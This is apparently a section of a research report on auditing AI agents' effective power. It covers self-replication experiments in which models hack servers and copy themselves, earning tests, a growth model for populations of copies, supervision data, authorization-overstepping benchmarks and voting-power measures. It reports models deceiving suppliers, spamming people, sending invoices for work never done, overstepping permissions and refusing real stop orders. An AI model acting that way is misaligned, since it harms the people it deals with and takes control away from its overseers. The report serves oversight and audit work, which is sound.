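*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, May 2026) reported the first test to combine these stages. Each agent received one instruction and then worked without further human input. The agent had to break into another computer through a flaw in a web application, copy a model and its harness there, and start the model. An attempt succeeded if the copy responded to requests.

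Many models refused to take part. The researchers' main results leave out those runs, which is reasonable for a measure of capability. The last column of this table includes them:

| Model | Release | Success when the model did not refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% | 73% |
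| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Open weights | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open weights | 33% | 27% |

Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so those agents copied the larger Qwen model instead. Only the Qwen models made copies of themselves.

Breaking in was easier than copying. The larger Qwen model gained full control of the target in 64% of the runs where it did not refuse. It then handed the copying to a second agent, which found the model's files in only 26% of runs. This is consistent with AISI's finding that the later stages are harder.

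Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada with a single instruction. The model copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy spread to Finland, and the Finnish copy spread to India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and they ended the experiment while the last copy was still working.

The conditions were favourable, however. Each target had one flaw that was easy to exploit and no further defences. Each machine in the chain also had a powerful graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, which an ordinary web server lacks. Nobody tried to find or remove the copies, so the experiment hardly tested whether they could persist.

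AI agents can copy an open model between poorly defended machines with suitable hardware, but no published test has shown that the copies could survive for long once people tried to remove them. The Hugging Face incident is some evidence that agents can obtain computing power against real defences, since the agents involved gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. But they seem mainly to have been trying to get passing scores, not to copy themselves.

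Developers' safety policies now give replication less weight. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's policy at first listed autonomous replication among the capabilities that would require stronger safeguards, but the 2026 version does not. OpenAI has moved it to a research category that does not delay a model's release.

### A simulated vending machine

Testing whether an agent can earn money is harder, because the agent needs customers. Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents run businesses, has used both simulated and real customers.

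In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model manages a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for one simulated year. It starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee, and the run ends early if it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. The model searches for suppliers, negotiates with them by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries can arrive late, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The model's score is its bank balance at the end.

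OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Vending-Bench in September 2026 with an average of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives $14,428 for the cheaper GPT-6 Sol. Newer models do not always earn more, as the same report gives $11,182 for Claude Opus 5 and $9,235 for its successor, Claude Opus 5.5. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, roughly four times Astra's result.

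The scores leave out the cost of running the model, which averaged $810 a year for Astra and $104 for Sol. With this cost and the initial $500 deducted, Astra made $14,205 and Sol $13,824, or about $1.60 each for every one of the year's 8,760 hours. Sol's lower running cost offset most of the difference between their scores.

Some models deceived their suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 once told a new supplier that its previous distributor's prices were about 21% lower than they really were. In another run, a supplier matched a quote the model had made up. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for, and Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that it should conceal duplicate shipments. A real supplier might check its records, demand payment or stop delivering, so these methods could earn less outside the simulation. A model can score high without them, since Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Astra never lied.

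### Businesses with real money

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run a real shop. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) reports that the model could research suppliers, respond to customers, set prices and manage stock. But the first phase was not profitable, because mistakes accumulated and customers could exploit discounts. The second phase went better after the two companies introduced a newer model, revised instructions, more tools and new roles. Because they made these changes together, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from its tools and instructions.

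In a related experiment, an AI agent ran a kiosk in the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*, with a second agent as its chief executive. Futurism reports that the business started with $1,000 and failed financially after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Reporters contributed to the failure by manipulating the agent into giving away all its stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

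Later tests let the agents choose their own business. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven leading models each received $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours, they had earned nothing. Together they had spent about $360 on purchases and $2,800 on the computing needed to run the models, a loss of about $6.30 an hour for each agent.

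Several agents tried to make money by bothering strangers. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from an online forum and sent them so many messages that one recipient complained publicly. Qwen 3.8 sent so much email that its providers blocked it. It then used the payment company Stripe to invoice people more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs cancelled all the invoices at once. Other agents did very little, and one put itself to sleep for more than 40 hours straight.

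The most recent test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, follows 15 businesses run by some of the strongest public models, five each by Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that each business began on 30 November 2026 with $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card and the means to take payments, build a website and advertise. The rules forbade unsolicited messages and required delivery within 24 hours.

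All 15 businesses lost money:

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Together the 15 businesses lost $2,742, or about $2.40 an hour each, before the cost of running the models. GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent the least. It interpreted the 24-hour rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. Claude Fable 5.2 was much better at finding customers, but it spent more on advertising than it earned. Its business selling funeral programmes brought in the most money, $338, but also made the largest loss, $503. An assessor who looked only at profit would therefore rank an inactive model above one that was better at selling.

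These results are weaker evidence than they may seem, because many sound businesses would also lose money in their first three days, and no human founders worked under the same rules for comparison. The only human benchmark Faisal gives is the share of advertising clicks that led to purchases, which was 1.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 4% for a typical business run by people.

### Paid freelance work

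Agents could also earn money by doing jobs that people already pay for. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests whether they can do such work well enough. Its 240 projects, described in Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, come from the freelance market in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. Each agent receives the client's instructions and files and must deliver the finished work. People then compare it with a professional's work on the same project. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good.

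The best rate was 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that three newer models beat every earlier one. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, gives rates of 16.1% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. These figures date from July 2026, and the companies have since released stronger models.

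Part of the increase came from better conditions for the agents. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes a virtual computer with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours for each project. A second agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent then revised it. As 新智元 notes, Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project and the other models $50, so the comparison is not quite fair. US export controls interrupted the test after Fable 5 attempted 218 of the 240 projects. If it had failed all the remaining ones, its success rate would still have been 14.6%.

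The automation rate alone is weak evidence of whether an agent could cover its own costs. The projects were worth about $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. If clients paid the full price for acceptable work and nothing for the rest, an agent with a success rate of 16.1% would earn about $97 per attempt, less than the $150 Fable 5 was allowed to spend. The agent might do better if it spent less than the limit or took only projects it was likely to complete, and worse if its successes were mostly on cheap projects.

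To keep finding clients, an agent would also need to know when its work was good enough to deliver. When the Center for AI Safety tried using AI systems as judges, the systems overestimated GPT-5.5's automation rate almost threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted a fake image of a three-dimensional model, and a judge could detect the fake only by opening the model itself.

Newer models that score well on benchmarks still fall short at paid work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities.

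### What simulated services leave out

A simulated bank or shop reproduces only the parts of the real one that its designers thought to include. Four omissions most affect estimates of how much an agent could earn.

Real companies may check identity by asking for documents, a face on camera or a phone number that belongs to a real person, and they can change the check when people learn to defeat it. RepliBench includes only a simple version of such a check. In the Make Me a Million test, some of the models would not give false information even when a form required personal details. Claude Fable 5.2 refused to enter a made-up date of birth, while Gemini 4 Neon entered one twice. Whether an agent gets past such a form therefore depends on its willingness to give false information as well as its skill.

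Companies keep checking customers for fraud after they open an account. RepliBench simulates payment processors and cloud providers where it can, so its agents do not have to evade these checks. Qwen 3.8 faced real checks and lost its ability to send email within three days.

The simulated vending machine also leaves out customers' trust. Its sales depend on factors such as the weather, the season and the price, but a real customer may also want to know who is selling the product and whether a refund will arrive. Trust takes time to build, which is another reason three-day tests may underestimate what an agent could eventually earn.

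An AI system has no legal standing, so it can't own a bank account or be a party to a contract. A person or company has to hold the account and answer for what the agent does. GPT-6.2 Astra would not accept websites' terms of service for its businesses, and asked for human help 21 times. An agent can use somebody else's legal identity, with or without that person's knowledge, but it then depends on that person not closing the account.

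A deployed agent may already have much of what these tests leave out. The company in the earlier example has passed its bank's identity checks, has customers who trust it and can sign contracts. Its agent can use all of this from the first day, along with widely used payment tools. Simulated tests leave out resistance, which makes them too easy, but a test that starts with a new business may be too hard because the agent lacks these advantages. To learn what the company's agent could earn, an investigator would have to test it under the company's own conditions, for instance with a copy of the company's accounts and a small real budget.

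### How fast a population of copies could grow

A simple model shows how earnings, the cost of new copies and other people's resistance combine. Let s be the surplus that each copy earns per hour after paying its own running costs, and k the cost of starting a new copy. Let d be the fraction of copies that other people shut down each hour. If the copies spend their whole surplus on making more copies, the population grows at the hourly rate

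s/k − d

and the time it takes to double is

ln 2 / (s/k − d)

where ln 2 is about 0.693. Suppose that an agent has a surplus of $1 an hour and a new copy costs $200. Without any shutdowns, the growth rate is 1/200, or 0.5% an hour, so the population doubles in about 139 hours, or just under six days. If people shut down 0.4% of the copies each hour, the growth rate falls to 0.1% and doubling takes about 693 hours, or 29 days. If they shut down more than 0.5%, the population shrinks.

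The threshold has a simple explanation. A copy needs 200 hours to earn the cost of its replacement. At a shutdown rate of 0.5% an hour, the average copy lasts exactly 200 hours. The following table shows what would happen to 100 copies over 30 days:

| Copies shut down per hour | Average life of a copy | Population after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | About 3,660 |
| 0.4% | 250 hours | About 205 |
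| 0.5% | 200 hours | 100 |
| 0.6% | 167 hours | About 49 |

Near the threshold, a small change in the shutdown rate or a small improvement in the agent can therefore determine whether the population grows or dies out. If the surplus doubles to $2 an hour, the doubling time without shutdowns falls by half, from 139 to 69 hours. With a shutdown rate of 0.4%, the doubling time falls from 693 to 116 hours, so growth becomes six times as fast. Defenders who are only just containing a population could lose control of it when a better model comes out.

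These figures are averages, and a small population can die out by chance even when the average is growing. If new copies and shutdowns both occur at random, a population that starts from a single copy eventually dies out with probability d divided by s/k. In the example, this is 0.4/0.5, or 80%. For a population that starts from ten copies, it is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. Removing copies early, while there are few, therefore raises the chance that the population dies out much more than removing the same number later.

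The model is too simple in several ways. Copies that all sell the same service would compete with each other, so the surplus would fall as their number grew. A cloud provider that recognized one copy could close the accounts of all of them on the same day, so shutdowns would not be independent. Defenders would probably try harder as the population became more noticeable. These effects would all slow growth, but theft would speed it up, because an agent that takes over someone else's machine, as in the experiment by Air and colleagues, does not have to pay $200 for a copy. The number of vulnerable machines with suitable processors, and how quickly their owners recovered them, would then limit growth.

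The surplus varied widely across the tests of earning. It was about $1.60 an hour on the simulated vending machine, about −$6.30 in Bottleneck Labs' experiment, and about −$2.40 in Andon Labs' real businesses, even before the cost of computing. The agents, tasks and rules also differed, so the simulation can't explain the whole gap, but the only positive figure comes from the test in which software played the suppliers and customers. When the surplus is negative, copies can't pay for themselves, and the population can grow only through theft or with money from someone else.

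None of the tests measured the shutdown rate. RepliBench includes tasks about staying in control of a machine, but simulated defenders do not show how long a copy would last against a real cloud provider's security staff. A test of whether an agent can gain resources therefore needs an estimate of how other people and companies would respond. Cloud providers, payment companies and email services can best supply this estimate because they can see how long fraudulent accounts last before somebody closes them.

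## How much independence agents are given, and whether they exceed it

Requiring a manager to approve each transfer limits a company's agent only if the manager reads the requests, so investigators need to know how closely people supervise agents in practice. The best evidence comes from AI developers' usage records. Whether an agent stays within the access and instructions it was given depends on its propensities, which researchers measure in controlled tests.

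### How long agents work without a person

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses data from Claude Code, the company's own coding agent, and from its public API, through which thousands of customers build agents on Claude. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish. The API covers many more kinds of work, but Anthropic can't reliably link the requests that belong to one session, so it studied individual tool calls there.

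Anthropic measured the length of turns in Claude Code. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

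Users also supervised differently as they gained experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, while those with 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. Experienced users interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic infers that experienced users had stopped approving each action and instead watched the agent, stepping in when something went wrong. This kind of supervision works well for code that a programmer can inspect before releasing it, but less well for irreversible actions. An interruption may come too late for an action like the deletion at PocketOS, which took nine seconds.

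Claude often stopped without being interrupted. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while only 11% of stops were to request approval before an action.

### Safeguards on individual tool calls

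Anthropic had Claude classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its API. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a required approval. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of calls, but less often on highly complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest ones (87%). In the sample, 0.8% of calls, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

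The 73% is probably too high. Anthropic checked Claude's classifications and found that those marked as having no human involvement were nearly always right, but some marked as having it were wrong. Claude may also have missed some human involvement, because a customer's staff could review an agent's work in a system Anthropic can't see.

Classifying calls one at a time also misses their combined effect. A call that reads a configuration file and one that logs in to a server may both look routine, even though together they give the agent access that nobody meant to grant. Anthropic also could not tell real actions from tests, and it believes that many of the riskiest calls came from security evaluations. Calls that traded cryptocurrency for profit averaged only 2.2 on its ten-point risk scale, but a single call may not show how much money is at stake or whether the trade took place.

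The figures cover how people used one provider's AI, Claude, in late 2025 and early 2026, and software engineering accounts for nearly half of the calls, so they are a weak guide to agents in banks or hospitals. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring the code that runs an agent without running the agent, which an auditor could do for a single deployment. The score would show how much independence the design allows, but not whether the people supervising the agent pay attention.

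### Deployment overhang and METR's time horizons

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people allow them. If this is right, the effective power of agents could grow quickly without any new model, because people supervised them less.

The longest turns grew smoothly instead of jumping with each model release, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. Anthropic's own staff also came to trust Claude Code more as its results improved. Between August and December 2025, its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This shows that people gave the agent more independence, but not how much more it could have handled.

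To suggest the size of the gap, Anthropic cites METR's time horizons. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The 99.9th percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the two figures are not directly comparable.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent works alone. For most tasks, METR pays skilled people to attempt the task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve to its success rate. One way to write such a curve is

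p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is h, because p is one half when t equals h.

METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. If an agent worked six times as fast, a task that takes a person five hours would take it 50 minutes, which is close to the longest turns in Claude Code. The gap between five hours and 42 minutes could therefore arise entirely because the first figure measures a person's working time and the second measures an agent's. METR's agents also work without human interaction or real consequences, whereas a turn in Claude Code ends as soon as Claude asks a question.

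A 50% success rate is also too low for most work that nobody checks. If β were 1, a model with a five-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on 75-minute tasks and 95% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes. A manager who gives such a model short tasks may want reliable results, in which case the model has less unused autonomy than the five-hour figure suggests.

Horizons have since become longer and less certain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A tenfold increase in horizon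 from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than a tenfold increase from 30 minutes to five hours.

METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Any deployment overhang is therefore likely to be largest in work where software can check the result, and smaller where an unsupervised agent would have to rely on its own judgement.

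### When approval becomes a habit

Claude Code originally asked by default for approval before every file change and shell command, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) explains. Later data suggest that this gave people less control than it seemed to. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests, though they rejected 39% of Claude's plans. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off altogether.

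A high approval rate could simply mean that most commands were safe. To test this, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Shi and DiFranzo had warned that constant approval can lead to habituation and superficial consent, and recommended placing checks before consequential steps that are hard to reverse.

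Anthropic's alternative is an automated check, which became the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026. A classifier reviews each tool call and blocks actions that seem irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89.0%. The testers caught only 6 that the classifier allowed, so together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. In Apollo Research's tests, the classifier missed 7% of commands designed to get past it, even after Anthropic had strengthened it.

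The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than a programmer whose files were at risk. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since users of the automated check get more work done. Even so, an auditor should not assume that a required approval is effective without evidence that the approver rejects bad requests. The auditor could get that evidence by repeating Anthropic's experiment, slipping a harmless imitation of a false payment into the manager's queue.

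### Taking more access than a task needs

In one case that the automated check blocked inside Anthropic, someone had asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) measures how often agents overreach like this without being prompted to. It defines power-seeking as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what the task requires.

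Their agents administer a Linux computer in a sandbox. For each task, the researchers set a baseline of the minimum resources and permissions it requires. An agent may raise its own privileges if the task requires it, and a judge, also a language model, flags the agent only when it exceeds the baseline. For example, if the task is to create a user account called "auditor" that can read log files, an agent that also gives itself unrestricted access without a password exceeds the baseline. The judge looks for five kinds of behaviour: self-preservation, increasing autonomy, acquiring resources, modifying the environment and concealment.

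Seven models each worked through a sequence of ten tasks, ten times under each of four conditions, for a total of 2,800 tasks. The instructions included a threat to terminate the model if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests, a warning that people would look for shortcuts, both, or neither. The threat did not make power-seeking more common. The judge flagged it in 1% of tasks with the threat alone and 2% with neither addition.

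The judge flagged 51 tasks, and human reviewers agreed on 40 of them, or 1.4% of all tasks. After this correction, the rates for individual models ranged from 0% for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with GPT-5.2 the next highest at 1.54%. Gemini's rate partly reflects hallucination. The model could see the names of later tasks and sometimes started one before anyone had assigned it, making up the instructions.

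As a positive control, Azarm and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire extra privileges, expand its role and ignore signals to stop. The judge flagged all 40 of these runs, so the low rates are not due to it missing obvious cases, though it may still miss subtle ones. The human reviewers read only a sample of the 2,749 tasks that the judge had cleared, found no errors, and assumed the judge was right about the rest. If the judge had missed power-seeking in 1% of the cleared tasks, the overall rate would be 2.4% instead of 1.4%.

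The rates also leave out refusals to stop, which Azarm and colleagues scored separately even though their definition of power-seeking includes resisting termination. In some runs, they sent the model a security alert that told it to abandon its work and included the correct verification code. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs. Claude's explanation was that someone might have stolen the code. That suspicion has some basis, because the alert arrived as an ordinary user message, but a refusal for any reason would be a problem for an operator who needs to stop an agent quickly.

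A low rate of power-seeking can also reflect a lack of persistence. Grok 4 Fast gave up on hard tasks after four or five turns (single steps by the agent) and completed at most 43% of its tasks in any condition. Across all models, power-seeking occurred in 8.7% of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns and 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. Agents that work for hours may therefore overstep more often than these short tests suggest.

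### Going beyond what the user asked

An agent can exceed its instructions without gaining any power. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks which emails she could delete. The agent recommends some, but has already deleted some of them. The deleted emails were only promotions, so a test for harm would not flag the deletion.

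Zhang and colleagues built their benchmark, AuthorizationBench, from 44 real cases in which an agent overstepped. For each case, they wrote a contract that lists the user's instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and the actions that the instruction does not authorize. They expanded the cases into 286 tasks by changing the setting, the stakes or the source of pressure on the agent. The sandbox does not block unauthorized actions, and the agent can always finish the task without them. The agent can also consult a simulated user, who refuses any proposal that goes too far.

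Zhang and colleagues ran every task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses. Agents exceeded their authorization in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The rate for each combination of model, effort and harness ranged from 10.5% to 26.6%. More reasoning made almost no difference overall, and combinations that completed more tasks did not overstep more or less often. The harness could matter, though, as GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in about 14% of runs in two of the harnesses and 18.9% in the third.

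In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under pressure from ordinary circumstances (23.5% of runs) than when they faced a malicious instruction meant to mislead them (17.6%). Developers have strong reasons to train models against attacks, which may explain part of the difference.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that did not. Asking may not be the cause, since some tasks may make the limits of the instruction more obvious and so prompt a question. The simulated user is also stricter than most real ones, and asking offers little protection if the user approves 97% of requests.

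### Judging when to ask and actually asking

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests whether models ask when they should. The benchmark has 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, context and a proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. In 48 matched pairs, only one feature is meant to change, such as whether the agent moves a file to the trash or deletes it permanently.

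When the user's instruction no longer covered a proposed action, the ten models chose to act 78 to 100 percentage points less often. Among the three computer science students who labelled the scenarios, votes for acting fell by only 28 points, from 81% to 53%.

Pochampally then gave the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. Every model asked the user less often than it had chosen to when judging the scenarios. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgements but asked the user anything in only 4.2% of the tasks. An auditor therefore can't learn how often an agent will check with its user by asking the model what it would do. The drop does not by itself show overstepping, because the models no longer saw the proposed action and could choose a safer one that needed no permission.

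Scores on such judgements are also easy to misread. Pochampally wrote a three-line keyword rule that agreed with the students more often than eight of the ten models did. Yet the rule's answer changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs, so it mostly did not respond to the features that should matter. Rewording the question without changing its meaning changed how often one model chose to act by up to 52.5 percentage points.

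### Why the rates differ

The three benchmarks give very different impressions of how often agents overstep:

| Benchmark | What counts | Type of task | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SysAdmin | Seeking power beyond what the task needs | Ordinary system administration | 0% to 5.56% of tasks, by model |
| AuthorizationBench | Taking a listed action that the user did not authorize | Situations based on past oversteps | 10.5% to 26.6% of runs, by combination |
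| DelegationBench | Choosing to act when most annotators would not | Short scenarios, many of them borderline | 20.2% to 58.8% of those scenarios, by model |

Much of the difference comes from the definitions. Deleting a few promotional emails without permission would count in AuthorizationBench, but it gains the agent nothing, so it would hardly count as power-seeking.

The measured rates also depend on the choice of tasks. Every task in AuthorizationBench recreates or adapts a situation in which a real agent went wrong, so its 19.2% is the rate at which agents overstep under known pressures, not in everyday tasks. Most SysAdmin tasks contain less temptation to overstep, although the shutdown threat was meant to add some.

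Ambiguous instructions also raise the rates. When Pochampally gave three models written rules that settled whether they should ask, the models' balanced accuracy was between 97.3% and 100%, and all six errors were unnecessary questions. A company could therefore reduce overstepping by stating exactly which payments need approval. Most users give looser instructions, and people disagree about what those instructions allow. Pochampally's three annotators all agreed on only 79 of the 156 scenarios.

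Models may also behave better when they suspect a test, which would make the measured rates of misbehavior too low. Azarm and colleagues made their sandbox realistic and searched the models' written reasoning for signs of suspicion, but a model can recognize a test without writing that down. Suspicion can also make behavior worse, as when Grok 4 refused a genuine order to stop because it took the order for an attempt to manipulate it.

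SysAdmin and AuthorizationBench also have no models in common. GPT-5.6 Sol's average rate in AuthorizationBench was about 15%, the lowest of the four models tested, but in DelegationBench it chose to act in 54.8% of the scenarios where most annotators would not, the third-highest rate of the ten models. An auditor therefore can't take a model's propensity from one benchmark and apply it to a different deployment.

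### What a low propensity changes

A low propensity makes misuse less likely but does not change what the agent could do. Suppose the company's agent handles 1,000 payments a month, sends 1% of them to the wrong account, and can transfer up to $20,000 at a time. If the bank never recovers the money and the account always holds enough, the company can expect to lose up to $200,000 a month. It can reduce this loss tenfold either by switching to a model that makes a tenth as many bad payments or by cutting the transfer limit to $2,000:

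| Share of bad payments | Transfer limit | Expected monthly loss, at most | Loss if all 1,000 payments go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $20,000 | $200,000 | $20 million |
| 0.1% | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20 million |
| 1% | $2,000 | $20,000 | $2 million |

The better model and the lower limit reduce the expected loss equally, but only the lower limit reduces the largest possible loss. The last column matters because the share of bad payments could rise above its measured level if the company changed the model or, as OpenAI found after the break-in at Hugging Face, the harness and instructions.

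An attacker who takes control of an agent can use all of its access, even if the agent would rarely misuse that access on its own. A low propensity for misuse is still valuable, particularly where an instruction is the only thing preventing an action. But an auditor should report that propensity separately from effective power, along with the conditions under which researchers measured it.

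## How other actors add to or limit an AI system's power

Permissions and transfer limits restrict an agent directly, but its effective power also depends on other people and systems. The company's agent needs a manager to approve its payments, employees to act on its emails and a bank to clear its transfers. Other agents may copy its methods, a competitor's purchasing agent may outbid it, and a cloud provider may shut it down. If any of these actors behaves differently, the agent's effective power changes, even if its model, tools and permissions stay the same.

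Political scientists have long treated power as a relation between actors. In 1957, Robert Dahl defined A's power over B as the extent to which A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Such power is easiest to measure where a fixed rule specifies who must agree to an action.

### The Banzhaf index

Suppose a large payment needs a request from the agent and approval from at least one of two reviewers. The payment then goes through with the agent and the first reviewer, the agent and the second reviewer, or all three. A participant is decisive in one of these combinations if withdrawing would stop the payment. The agent is decisive in all three. Each reviewer is decisive only in the combination that leaves out the other reviewer. That makes five decisive positions, three for the agent and one for each reviewer. A participant's Banzhaf index is its share of the decisive positions,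 so the agent's index is 3/5 and each reviewer's is 1/5.

Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, trace the idea to an earlier measure by Lionel Penrose, the probability that a participant is decisive when everyone else says yes or no at random. The two reviewers can vote in four ways, and the agent's request is decisive in three of them, so its Penrose measure is 3/4. Each reviewer's is 1/4. Dividing each figure by the total of all three gives the Banzhaf index. *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) instead uses the name "Banzhaf index" for the probability itself.

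The two figures can give different impressions when the rule changes:

| Approval needed | Agent's Banzhaf index | Agent's Penrose measure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| A single reviewer | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Either of two reviewers | 3/5 | 3/4 |
| Both of two reviewers | 1/3 | 1/4 |

Felsenthal and Machover warn that the Banzhaf index is reliable only for comparing participants under the same rule. An auditor comparing two rules should use the Penrose measure instead. By that measure, adding a second reviewer increases the agent's power if either reviewer can approve alone and halves it if both reviewers must approve.

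The Penrose measure can also put a price on controlling a participant. Suppose an outsider will gain $1 million if the payment goes through, will lose $1 million if it doesn't, and knows nothing about how anyone will vote. By Felsenthal and Machover's reasoning, controlling one participant is worth up to $1 million times that participant's measure. Under the rule that either reviewer can approve, this is $750,000 for the agent and $250,000 for a reviewer, so an attacker should prefer to take over the agent.

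A formal vote may also give its holder no power. From 1958 to 1972, Luxembourg had one vote under the main decision rule of what is now the EU's Council of Ministers. The other five members had four or two votes each, so their votes in favour always added up to an even number. A proposal needed 12 votes, so Luxembourg's vote could have changed the result only if the others had cast exactly 11, which was impossible. Before an AI system handles any requests, an auditor can calculate whether a reviewer is in the same position.

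### When reviewers approve everything

Both measures assume that each participant is equally likely to say yes or no. If the reviewers approve everything, the agent alone decides whether a payment goes through, although its index under the rule is still 3/5. Felsenthal and Machover therefore distinguish a priori voting power, which comes from the rule, from actual voting power. *Voting Power* similarly notes that in a real decision, how closely the participants' interests align may matter more than the rule.

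Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, used data from US and European elections to test the assumption that people vote at random, and rejected it. Under random voting, the chance that one vote decides an election among n voters would be proportional to 1/√n, but the data fit 1/n much better. A voter in an electorate 100 times as large is therefore about 100 times less likely to be decisive, not 10 times as random voting would imply. Gelman and colleagues recommend estimating power from observed votes when those are available.

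They define a voter's power as the probability that a side wins if the voter supports it, minus the probability that it wins if the voter supports the other side. An auditor can apply this definition to the company's agent. Let q be the probability that a reviewer approves a certain kind of request, and suppose the reviewers decide independently. If the agent makes no request, no payment happens. Its power over the payment is therefore

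1 − (1 − q)²

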